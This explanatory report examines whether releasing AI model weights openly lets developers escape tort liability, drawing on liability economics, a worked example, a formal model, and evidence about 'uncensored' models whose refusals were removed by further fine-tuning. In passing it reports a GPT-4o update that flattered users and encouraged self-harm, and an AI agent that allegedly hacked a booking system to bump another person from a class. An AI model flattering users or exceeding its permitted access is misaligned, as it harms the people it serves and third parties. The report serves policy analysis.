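# Open-weight release as a way around liability for frontier AI

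## Open weights, and how liability is meant to deter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek have all released open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests.

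When a model contributes to an injury, the victim may be able to sue under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. The prospect of paying should make AI companies more careful. It might also give them a reason to publish their weights, if they would owe less that way than by running the model as a service.

### What a release gives away

Training sets the weights by trial and correction. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes how developers give the model the first words of a sentence, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After enough rounds, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, gets it to follow instructions and to refuse some, such as requests for help making weapons.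 These refusals are one kind of safeguard; others are the filters and monitoring that a company adds around the model. But learned refusals are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them by fine-tuning the model again.

Most models that companies advertise as "open source" are only open-weight. The companies keep the training data and much of the code private. Outsiders can alter these models, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that they cannot rebuild them from scratch. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) break an AI system into eight components, from computing hardware and data to the people involved, and argue that a company can open each one to varying degrees. They object to policy based on weights alone. For liability, though, the weights matter most, because anyone with a copy can run and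 alter the model out of its maker's sight.

Several kinds of release fall between open and closed. In 2019 OpenAI released a language model in stages, publishing the smallest version in February and holding back the larger ones for fear of misuse. Anthropic gave one recent model to selected parties, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before offering it more widely. A developer can also give the weights to a single customer, as when OpenAI staff took those of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory under armed guard. A developer that chooses its recipients knows, at least at first, who has the model, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model.

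### Control after launch

After launch, the developer of a closed model can still watch for suspicious requests, check a user's age or profession before unlocking a capability, suspend accounts, and change or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the company's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main host for such models. If OpenAI stopped offering gpt-oss-120b, every existing copy would still work.

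The releaser, meaning the company or person that first publishes the weights, also cannot see how people use them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that the releaser cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, and that a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the download. Modified copies, or derivatives, also circulate, so many people can use a version that one person has tampered with. A copy that does harm may be several modifications and several countries away from the original. Casper and colleagues give this as one reason it is hard to establish who should answer for the harm.

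The difference is smaller in some ways than this suggests. Users get around closed models' safeguards with elaborate prompts, and a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API can remove them too, unless the developer notices. Ramakrishnan calls the closed developers' protections "decidedly imperfect". Running the largest open-weight models also takes a good deal of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models mainly from well-resourced groups. Even so, a closed developer that discovers a problem can fix it for everyone at once, while a developer that has released its weights can only publish a warning and a better version and hope that users switch.

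How much this matters depends on what open models can do. Nobel and colleagues say that open models often lag closed ones by only three months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

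### What open release is good for

The benefits of open weights also come from the loss of central control. Researchers outside the big companies need weights for much of their safety work, especially interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model and generally can't be done through an API. DeepSeek's release of R1, for instance, let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about a model.

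Open weights also help protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone, and the model's answers may be just as good. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 performed about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. Open weights also suit places with unreliable internet, speakers of languages that large developers neglect, and security teams that want to search their own systems for flaws without relying on an outside provider.

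One argument for open weights is that they help competition, because a start-up can build on a capable model without paying to train one or relying on a rival's API. Nobel and colleagues accept this but warn that technology giants can also use openness to entrench themselves. A related argument concerns influence abroad. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, contend that the models other developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI. Their paper was published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies and so has an interest in that conclusion. Ramakrishnan thinks wide adoption of American open models might help the United States set international norms, but adds that hostile governments could use the same weights for military purposes.

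Little of this has been measured. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they reasoned from figures for open-source software and open science. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models. The balance of benefit and risk will differ from one model to the next.

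### How the threat of a lawsuit works

The economic theory of liability starts with a party who might cause an accident and can spend money to make it less likely. In the model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), x is the amount the party spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if an accident happens. Society does best when the total cost, x + p(x)L, is as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar, and any spending beyond it would cost more than it saves. A party who expects to pay all of L faces the same total cost, and so has an incentive to choose the same level of care.

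Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. Suppose the damage would come to $2,000 and, with the fence as it is, has a one in ten chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $200 a year. Spending $50 a year on repairs cuts the chance to one in fifty and the expected loss to $40, so a dog owner who has to pay for the damage will make the repairs. A higher fence would halve the remaining risk, but it would cost another $100 a year and save only $20, so he will not build it, and nobody should want him to.

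Under negligence, the owner pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. A judge or jury decides this by comparing what he did with what a reasonably careful person would have done. The rule rests on a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in American law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. This duty is owed to anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. Courts make exceptions, sometimes large ones. An owner who keeps up his fence has done his duty, so the neighbour bears the remaining $40 of risk.

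Under strict liability, the owner pays for the car however good the fence was. He still makes only the $50 repairs, but he now bears the $40 himself and may decide that the dog is not worth it. So the choice of rule can affect whether people take up an activity, as well as how carefully they do it. AI developers can already be held liable for negligence. Strict liability applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as hesitant to add to it.

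Products liability is a set of rules for harm from defective products that a business sells or otherwise distributes. If a gate latch left the factory cracked, and a dog escaped and damaged a car as a result, the car's owner could sue the latch's manufacturer without proving carelessness. When the defect is in the design, courts in many states weigh the product's risks against its usefulness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes this test as closer to negligence. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025.

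Whichever rule applies, the victim normally has to prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant's carelessness made the difference. If a dog would have jumped a sound fence as easily as a broken one, the owner's failure to mend the fence did not cause the damage. AI makes causation harder to prove. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

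All of this assumes that the person responsible will pay. A dog owner with only $500 loses $500 whether the damage is $2,000 or $20,000, so he is "judgment-proof" and will take only as much care as a $500 loss warrants. Shavell shows that this problem is milder under negligence, where proper care removes liability altogether, than under strict liability, where it only makes an accident less likely. Another owner may have plenty of money but avoid paying because nobody knows whose dog it was. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish the two cases because they affect incentives differently. Lack of assets caps what the injurer pays. Anonymity reduces the expected payment proportionally, so a person with a one in four chance of facing a claim expects to pay a quarter of any loss. Courts can make up for anonymity by awarding more against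 the injurers whom victims do find, but larger awards don't deter someone who can't pay them.

Large companies can be judgment-proof too, because the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, whether its weights are open or closed. For harms on that scale, the form of release has less effect on what the company stands to lose.

Most of the benefits of open release go to people other than the releaser, and Ramakrishnan objects to general strict liability for this reason. A company that pays for all the harm an activity causes but receives only part of the benefit will do less of that activity than society would want. Under negligence, a court can consider those wider benefits when it decides whether the company acted reasonably.

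### The claim in five steps

Given the rules of liability and the loss of control after release, one can argue that making AI companies pay for harm could leave the public less safe.

1. Closed developers are easy to find and sue. They have names, addresses and assets, and they run the model that did the harm. The record of lawsuits up to December 2026 bears on this directly.
2. Releasers are liable for less. Products liability may not reach a model that a company gives away with no commercial motive, and software licences commonly include a disclaimer under which the user gives up claims against the author. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects the idea that generosity excuses carelessness. The relevant cases are the licence terms themselves, a tort suit against a releaser, gun makers' immunity from suits over criminal misuse, the American bills on AI liability and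 the European Union's exemption for open-source software.
3. Victims cannot in practice sue modifiers, the people who change a released model and use or republish the result, because so many of them are anonymous or have no money. Copies with the safeguards stripped out put this to the test.
4. Liability therefore favours open release. That follows only if the damages a company avoids are worth more to it than the income and control it gives up, and the record of which companies have released weights shows whether any of them behaved that way.
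5. Harm therefore rises while deterrence falls, since a judgment against the original source does nothing about the copies. Printed-gun files, file-sharing programs and cryptocurrency software have already confronted courts with this difficulty.

The argument has weaknesses. Many open-weight models reach the public through a deployer, a business that runs the model in its own product, and a deployer may be as easy to sue as any closed developer. If courts do hold releasers responsible, a victim who can collect nothing from the modifier will turn to the releaser as the nearest company with money. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes the opposite prediction on the basis of that prospect. It argues against proposals in California, New York and other states on the grounds that liability for what others do with a model will frighten developers away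 from open release. The two predictions cannot both be right about the same rule, because the first assumes that releasers escape liability and the second assumes that they bear it.

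## When liability would make open release the cheaper choice

The suggestion that a company might publish its weights to avoid paying damages appears in the comments on a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum used by people who work on AI risk. It came out of a debate about who should pay when someone misuses a product and can't cover the damages. In *Principles for Product Liability (With Application to AI)*, johnswentworth (2023) had proposed that the user should pay for small harms, and the maker for most of any harm far beyond what the user owns. For example, someone who goes on a shooting spree soon owes more than he has, so the gun's manufacturer or seller would pay most of the damages.

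Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if people can make deals cheaply, it hardly matters whom the law holds liable, because they will divide the cost among themselves by contract. A gun shop that had to pay for shootings could require each buyer to take out insurance, and insurers would charge risky buyers more or turn them away. If only the shooter is liable, no such deal comes about, because he has nothing to pay with. Compulsory insurance does not help if he steals the gun. For technologies that can do enormous harm, Erdil would therefore put liability on the largest company involved in production, which can pay and pass the cost along. He accepts that this favours big companies.

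Open release breaks that chain of contracts. One commenter pointed out that the supplier of open-source software cannot stop a customer from deleting the line of code that forbids misuse, and cannot charge a risky customer more, because it charges nobody. Open source would then be viable only where products cause little harm to third parties. Someone replied that this was true of AI models for now, since cheap fine-tuning could undo their safeguards. But another commenter thought that openness might protect the supplier from liability, that Meta might be publishing its Llama models partly for this reason, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might one day do something similar. The commenter was guessing and gave no evidence about Meta's motives.

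According to a further comment, the escape might not last, because a licence is a contract and legislatures often override contracts. In California, for example, state law overrides much of what a lease says, and a legislature could also override the terms on which people download a model. Developers might also avoid liability by moving abroad. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that strong liability in one country may push AI development into countries without it, where victims may struggle to enforce a judgment.

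### The prediction that liability suppresses open release

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton had already predicted the reverse in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). They warned that liability for what users do would expose open developers to severe risk, even under a law that treats open and closed developers alike. Both would be liable for the same kinds of harm, but only closed developers can restrict their users. Some closed developers are confident enough of their control to promise customers protection against copyright claims. Open developers also tend to have less money than the largest AI companies, most of which keep their models closed.

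Openness can also supply evidence for a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Stability AI, which plaintiffs sued over its use of LAION, a public dataset that allegedly included their work. A developer that hides its training data runs less legal risk for the same conduct. But the added risk comes from publishing data, which most developers that release model weights don't do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) went further in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, writing that open developers would find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to meet a duty to answer for downstream use. Their co-authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all have a stake in open release.

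People who want to discourage dangerous releases expect liability to help. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some future models will be too risky to open, at least at first, and proposes liability as one way to enforce caution. Developers would pay for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen or that due care would have avoided. One way to show due care is to keep the ability to limit harm after release, but a developer who releases the weights openly gives up that ability.

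A developer can still take precautions before releasing a model openly. Stability AI removed inappropriate images from the training data of later versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after users found the safety filter easy to switch off. Seger and colleagues also concede that liability is hard to enforce when a malicious person uses a developer's model to harm someone. The argument that open release lets developers escape liability depends on that difficulty.

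The greater concern in AI Frontiers is uncertainty. State proposals often exempt cheap models or those trained with little computing power, so the burden begins near the frontier. Above those thresholds, a releaser would face liability of unknown size, judged largely by closed developers' customs. A jury considering what a careful company does might hear about monitoring and account bans that no releaser could copy.

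Companies that release models would gain from an exemption, so their warnings should be treated with some caution, though this interest doesn't make them wrong. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that appeals to "democratization" and "innovation" are a strategy for winning exemptions from regulation.

### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers can test both predictions. A company can earn 100 by running its model as a closed service. The service causes expected harm of 60, and the company pays for half of it, so it keeps 70. The company can instead publish the weights, give up the service income and earn R from its other products. Open release raises the expected harm to 90 because the company loses control of the model, but the company pays for only 5% of that harm, or 4.5.

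The company does better by opening the model if R − 4.5 is greater than 70, so R must exceed 74.5. Without liability, R would have to exceed 100. A company with an R of 80 would therefore open its model because of liability. Now suppose that the releaser also pays half. It then owes 45, so R must exceed 115. A company with an R of 110 would open its model if there were no liability, but now keeps it closed.

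| Liability rule | Closed service keeps | Releaser pays | Company opens if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Closed company pays half, releaser 5% | 70 | 4.5 | 74.5 |
| Both pay half | 70 | 45 | 115 |

Both predictions can therefore be right, under different liability rules. Liability stops favouring open release when the releaser must pay 30, the same amount as the closed company, which is a third of the harm from the open model. If open release did no more harm than the closed service, the threshold would be one half, the same share that the closed company pays. How much more harm open release does is uncertain and varies with the type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six did not fully assess the risk that open models add. In their own analysis, the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable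 for fake sexual images of real people.

When the company with an R of 80 opens its model, expected harm rises from 60 to 90, while the damages it pays fall from 30 to 4.5. Victims might recover some of the difference from deployers, but little from modifiers they cannot find or who have no money. The example leaves out the wider benefits of open release, which could outweigh the extra harm.

The 5% share is an assumption, and Choi would dispute it. He argues that special treatment for open source rests on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. A court might still assign the releaser a small share because other parties contributed more. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped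 someone else out. Responsibility for harm like this could fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent or the user, and it is even harder to divide when the model is open.

The kind of liability matters too. Suppose reasonable care would cost the closed company 10 and, under a negligence rule, free it from liability. It would then keep 90, and with the releaser still paying 4.5, R would have to exceed 94.5. Only companies with an R between 94.5 and 100 would open their models because of liability, a much narrower range than when the closed company pays however careful it is. A closed company can also recover some of the damages it pays by raising its prices, as Erdil's gun shop does, and each unit it recovers raises the break-even value of R by one.

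If the model were dangerous enough to make both harms five times as large, the company would owe 150 on earnings of 100 from a closed service, so it would not offer one. It could then either release the weights or shelve the model. The expected harm from releasing the weights would be 450, but with a 5% share the company would owe only 22.5, so release would be worthwhile for any R above that. In reality, regulators, the company's reputation and the limits of its assets would also affect the decision.

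### Which companies have enough to gain

R is high for a company that sells something people buy more of when models are free. Chip makers are an example, because everyone who runs an open model needs hardware. An article in Lawfare lists the chip maker Nvidia, along with IBM and Meta, among the companies behind advanced open models. A cloud company can publish the weights and charge for the computers that run them, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it doesn't depend on selling access to a model. A company that releases a model can also build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

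R is low for a company that earns its money from subscriptions and API fees. If it published its best model, any cloud company could sell the same service without paying to train it. The company can still afford to release a weaker model. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a more capable model that it kept closed. AI Frontiers predicts that, if frontier models keep getting more expensive, only firms with other lucrative businesses will share them, and even those firms may not do so for long.

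A late entrant may open its model even if R is modest, because few customers would pay for its closed service and so it would give up little revenue. With so few customers, it also has little liability to avoid, and it would probably release the weights anyway to get developers' attention.

The value of openness to a company also depends on competition. Xu and colleagues model a developer that supplies a deployer for two periods and faces a rival in the second. Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, but the published tools and information also make it easier for the deployer to switch to the rival. The deployer also learns how to get good results from the model it already uses, which gives it a reason to stay.

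If this learning is weak, the developer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can, expecting to lose the deployer later. If the learning is somewhat stronger, the developer restricts openness to keep the deployer from leaving. If it is stronger still, the developer can be more open again, because the deployer's own experience keeps it from leaving. As the learning strengthens, the developer therefore becomes less open and then more open, even though the law hasn't changed.

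Meta published Llama's weights through 2025 but introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Competition alone could explain such a change, so a change in release policy is not by itself evidence that liability affects the decision.

### A formal model of an openness exemption

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies laws that burden closed models and exempt open ones. It analyzes a game between the developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Openness, written ω, runs from 0, where the developer releases nothing, to 1, where every component is public and free of restrictions. A value near 0 means a closed model. The base model starts with performance α₀. The game has four steps.

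1. A regulator announces a threshold θ, the level of openness at which a model counts as open source, and a penalty p for models below it. The penalty stands for the cost of meeting the rules from which open models are exempt.
2. The developer and the specialist bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer chooses ω.
4. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and, if so, how far to raise its performance, from α₀ to α₁.

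Revenue equals final performance, α₁. The payoffs are:

Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω is below θ

Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

As openness, ω, rises, the developer loses its share of the revenue, δ, and gains a reputational benefit, ε. It pays α₀ω to document and release the model. The cost of running the model, c for each unit of performance, shifts from the developer to the specialist. The specialist's cost of improving the model is divided by ω, so a nearly closed model is extremely expensive to improve.

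Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards. For a given level of openness, the specialist's best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

The specialist takes part as long as its share of revenue covers its running costs, which it does at every cost level tested. The developer anticipates this. Its payoff jumps by p at the threshold θ, so it never stops just short of θ. Its best choice is 0, θ, 1 or one of two intermediate values that come from a quadratic equation.

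Without regulation, developers of strong base models usually stay closed, because they can sell access without a specialist's help. Weak models and large reputational gains favour partial openness. With regulation, the developer compares the penalty with the cost of complying. Qiu and colleagues give the penalty at which it is indifferent as

p* = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

The developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty if it is below p*, but opens the model just enough to reach the threshold θ if the penalty is higher. A stricter threshold or a stronger base model raises p*, and a larger reputational gain lowers it.

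This formula is unreliable because it assumes the model's final performance is the same whether or not the developer opens it, even though the specialist can improve the model only if it is open. In one of the paper's own examples, the developer opens at a penalty of 0.05, while the formula puts the minimum penalty needed at about 0.195. Directly comparing the developer's payoffs from opening and not opening puts that minimum at about 0.034. The formula gets the direction of the effect right but not the size of the penalty needed.

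The same example shows how a penalty can leave both sides better off. The base model is weak, with α₀ at 0.1. Without regulation, it stays closed and each side earns about 0.048. The regulator then sets θ at 0.6 and p at 0.05. The developer's agreed share of closed revenue rises from 53% to 97%, the developer opens the model to 0.6, and the specialist raises performance to 0.275. The developer earns 0.058 and the specialist earns 0.109. Without the penalty, the developer could take the 97% share and then close the model, leaving the specialist with almost nothing. The threat of the penalty makes the deal credible, and the developer never has to pay it.

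For a strong base model (α₀ = 1), an openness threshold that the developer chooses to meet makes the model more open and raises the specialist's profit, but lowers the developer's. If the threshold is too strict relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so both are worse off and the model is no more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both extreme, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

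The penalty works like liability that falls only on closed models. The larger it is, the more developers choose to open, as expected under the escape argument. But Qiu and colleagues' model includes no victims or damages. A harmless closed model and a dangerous one incur the same p, and a developer that meets the threshold pays nothing, whatever people do with the weights. This setup rules out the possibility that liability discourages open release. In the worked example above, staying closed adds 25.5 to the developer's bill when a releaser would pay 5% of the harm, but saves 15 when a releaser would pay half. The second case would require a negative penalty. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition among several developers.

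They also compare their results with two sets of data on real releases. The first covers 15 models and compares each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, with the share of its components that the developer kept closed. Stronger models tend to be more closed. The second covers 39 models released up to December 2024 and compares their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Closed models generally score higher than open ones. Both patterns fit the prediction for a world without regulation, but the comparison does not test how developers respond to a threshold or a penalty.

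The match is also weaker than it looks. The MMLU data label two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 2 as closed, although anyone can download their weights. At the top, the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 87.3%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3, released six months later, scores 87.2%. The measure of openness is a bigger problem for questions of liability, because it rates Llama 3 as 80% closed and GPT-4 as 82% closed, even though anyone could copy and alter Llama 3 while OpenAI kept control of GPT-4.

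## Modified copies whose makers cannot be found or cannot pay

Llama is also the Western model family whose safeguards people most often remove. They publish the results as "uncensored" models, which anyone can download. These models are a good test of whether victims can sue modifiers, because there are thousands of them, criminals use some, and their makers are often known only by a username.

### How many there are and what people do with them

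The newest systematic count of stripped models is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security research company. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 labelled 3,471 as original stripped models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 as compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. No human checked the labels, and 10a Labs did not measure GPT-5's error rate.

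In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped of their safeguards by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

Many models carry no useful description, so a keyword search misses them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead mapped the models and datasets each one was built from, and used software to infer from these links which models were uncensored. Starting from 1,218 models with known labels, they identified 11,598 uncensored models. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. In their tests, uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests and ordinary models answered 23%.

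The average of 15,461 downloads across those 11,598 models exaggerates the demand for stripped copies. Seven of the ten most downloaded are originals, such as Mistral-7B, that their developers published with few safeguards or none, and they account for about 40% of all the downloads. Only 8% of the models passed 10,000 downloads. Hugging Face also counts every request for a model's files, including automated ones, so the number of people downloading is smaller than the number of downloads.

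The evidence of criminal use comes mostly from what people build and what they say to each other. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running uncensored models. Sexual role-play was the most common service, and ten of the sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. In three underground forums they found 32 listings related to such models, and experienced users were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale there. One of those chatbots, WormGPT, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open model that had no safeguards to remove.

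10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. GPT-5 classified 411 of them, a quarter, as malicious by design. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. Most of the applications have small audiences. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, an average of seven each.

Other evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. Security researchers told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that criminals can now run a capable open model themselves rather than buy one, but that much of the AI-made malware seen so far is poor. Harm from images is better documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight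 image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. None of these sources counts victims or losses from text models with their safeguards removed, so nobody knows how much harm the thousands of copies have done.

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. The head of one AI security company told Michigan Public that the work once took a senior data scientist but can now be done with a $400 laptop. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original stripped models a month before a free tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterward.

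Developers have tried to build safeguards that resist tampering. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any of them, so developers can at most make removal laborious. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, similarly concluded in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, that people who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

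### Who holds the copies

Most modifiers appear to be hobbyists. In 10a Labs' survey, 61% of the 1,055 accounts that produced stripped models published only one. A hobbyist may earn nothing from the model and own little that a court could take. Some work openly, such as Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool and defends it under his own name. He told Michigan Public that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that a handful of companies should not decide what people may ask them.

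A criminal who strips the safeguards from a model for his own use already risks prison. The prospect of damages adds little deterrence, and he will try to hide from his victims in the same way he hides from the police.

A business that deploys a modified model is much easier to sue. Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models at published prices, and it commissioned one of them from the developer of Dolphin, a popular uncensored series. Muah.AI, a site Lin and colleagues studied, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Someone harmed through such a service can identify a defendant that has income. But other accounts republished Venice's commissioned model 73 times, and the company has no more control over those copies than any other releaser would.

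Someone who only downloads a stripped model has harmed nobody and owes nothing. Police forces can use these models to simulate terrorist attacks, and security researchers use them too. Downloaders can also be victims. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face. The scan found five supposedly uncensored models that carried malware, posted by two pseudonymous accounts. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by November 27, 2026, when all five were still online.

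### Suing a modifier

Suppose one of those downloaders loses her savings to the malware and decides to sue, but doesn't know whom to name. In the United States she can file the case against an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order Hugging Face to hand over what it knows about the account. Many courts will want some evidence that her claim is sound before they unmask anyone, because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech. Even if the court grants the order, Hugging Face may have only a throwaway email address and the internet address of a service that hides its users' locations.

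An injured person who finds the maker of a modified copy still needs a court with authority over him. An American court will usually ask whether he aimed his conduct at the state where it sits, and he can answer that he put a file online for the whole world. He may also live abroad, as 10a Labs reports of one of the busiest republishers of models stripped of their safeguards, whom it places in Cyprus.

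She then has to link her loss to his copy. In the malware case this is fairly easy, because the harmful program is in the file she downloaded. It would be much harder for someone who lost the same amount to a scammer who wrote his emails with a stripped model. The scammer ran the model on his own computer, so no company has a record of what he asked it. Unless the police seize that computer, the victim may have no way to show which model wrote the emails. The modifier would also argue that the scammer's own choice caused the loss, as would the original releaser.

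If the modifier ignores the case, the court can rule against him by default, but the victim still has to find wages, savings or property to seize. If those assets are in another country, she has to persuade a court there to enforce the judgment. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments against AI developers. That would help if the defendant has assets somewhere, but if he has none, a lawyer who takes a share of the winnings will probably decline the case.

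A victim needs to succeed at all four steps. If her chance at each is slightly less than even, her overall chance is about one in twenty.

### What the modifier stands to lose

In Shavell's model, a party whose assets A are smaller than the loss can lose only A, so he minimises x + p(x)A, the cost of his care plus the damages he expects to pay. Care costs him the same as anyone else, but reducing the risk saves him less, so he takes less care than someone who could pay for the whole loss.

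Suppose a stripped model has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. A precaution costing $50,000, such as testing the model and removing its most dangerous knowledge, would cut the risk to 2%. Expected harm would fall from $100,000 to $20,000, a saving to society of $80,000 for $50,000. But the modifier owns only $10,000, so they could pay at most 1% of the damages if the harm occurred.

| Who is counting | Expected cost without the precaution | With it | Saving |
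|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Modifier under strict liability | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |
| Modifier under negligence | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Strict liability, caught one time in twenty | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| Negligence, caught one time in twenty | $50 | $0 | $50 |

Negligence does slightly better because a careful modifier is not liable for the remaining 2% risk, as he would be under strict liability. The difference matters only for modifiers with much more money. Ignoring how the cost of the precaution reduces his assets, a modifier who is certain to be caught would take it under negligence if he had at least $500,000, and under strict liability if he had at least $625,000.

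Anonymity can leave a modifier with too little incentive to take the precaution, even if he can pay in full. A modifier with $1 million would take it only if victims found him at least 50% of the time under negligence, or 62.5% of the time under strict liability.

A modifier with $10,000 could not buy a $50,000 precaution anyway, but he can keep the model to himself. He would give up only what he gets from publishing it, such as donations or the respect of other hobbyists. If he would certainly have to pay, he should hold back unless publication is worth more than $1,000 to him. If he has a one in twenty chance of paying, that threshold falls to $50.

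A releaser with $10 billion that might cause $1 trillion of harm could also pay only a hundredth of what it might owe. It will take precautions against the ordinary harms it can pay for, but it has too little reason to spend money preventing the worst ones.

### How far wide release dilutes deterrence

Other people's modified copies reduce a modifier's expected liability only if they make it harder to prove that his copy caused the harm, which they can do under the but-for test. If a scammer would otherwise have used another model with its safeguards removed that worked as well, the modifier can argue that the victim would have lost her money anyway, and every other modifier can make the same argument.

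Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proof in similar situations. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she could not show which of them had made the pills. Each company would pay according to its market share. But those pills were interchangeable, and the companies had money. Stripped models differ in what they can do, and nobody knows their market shares because people copy the files freely.

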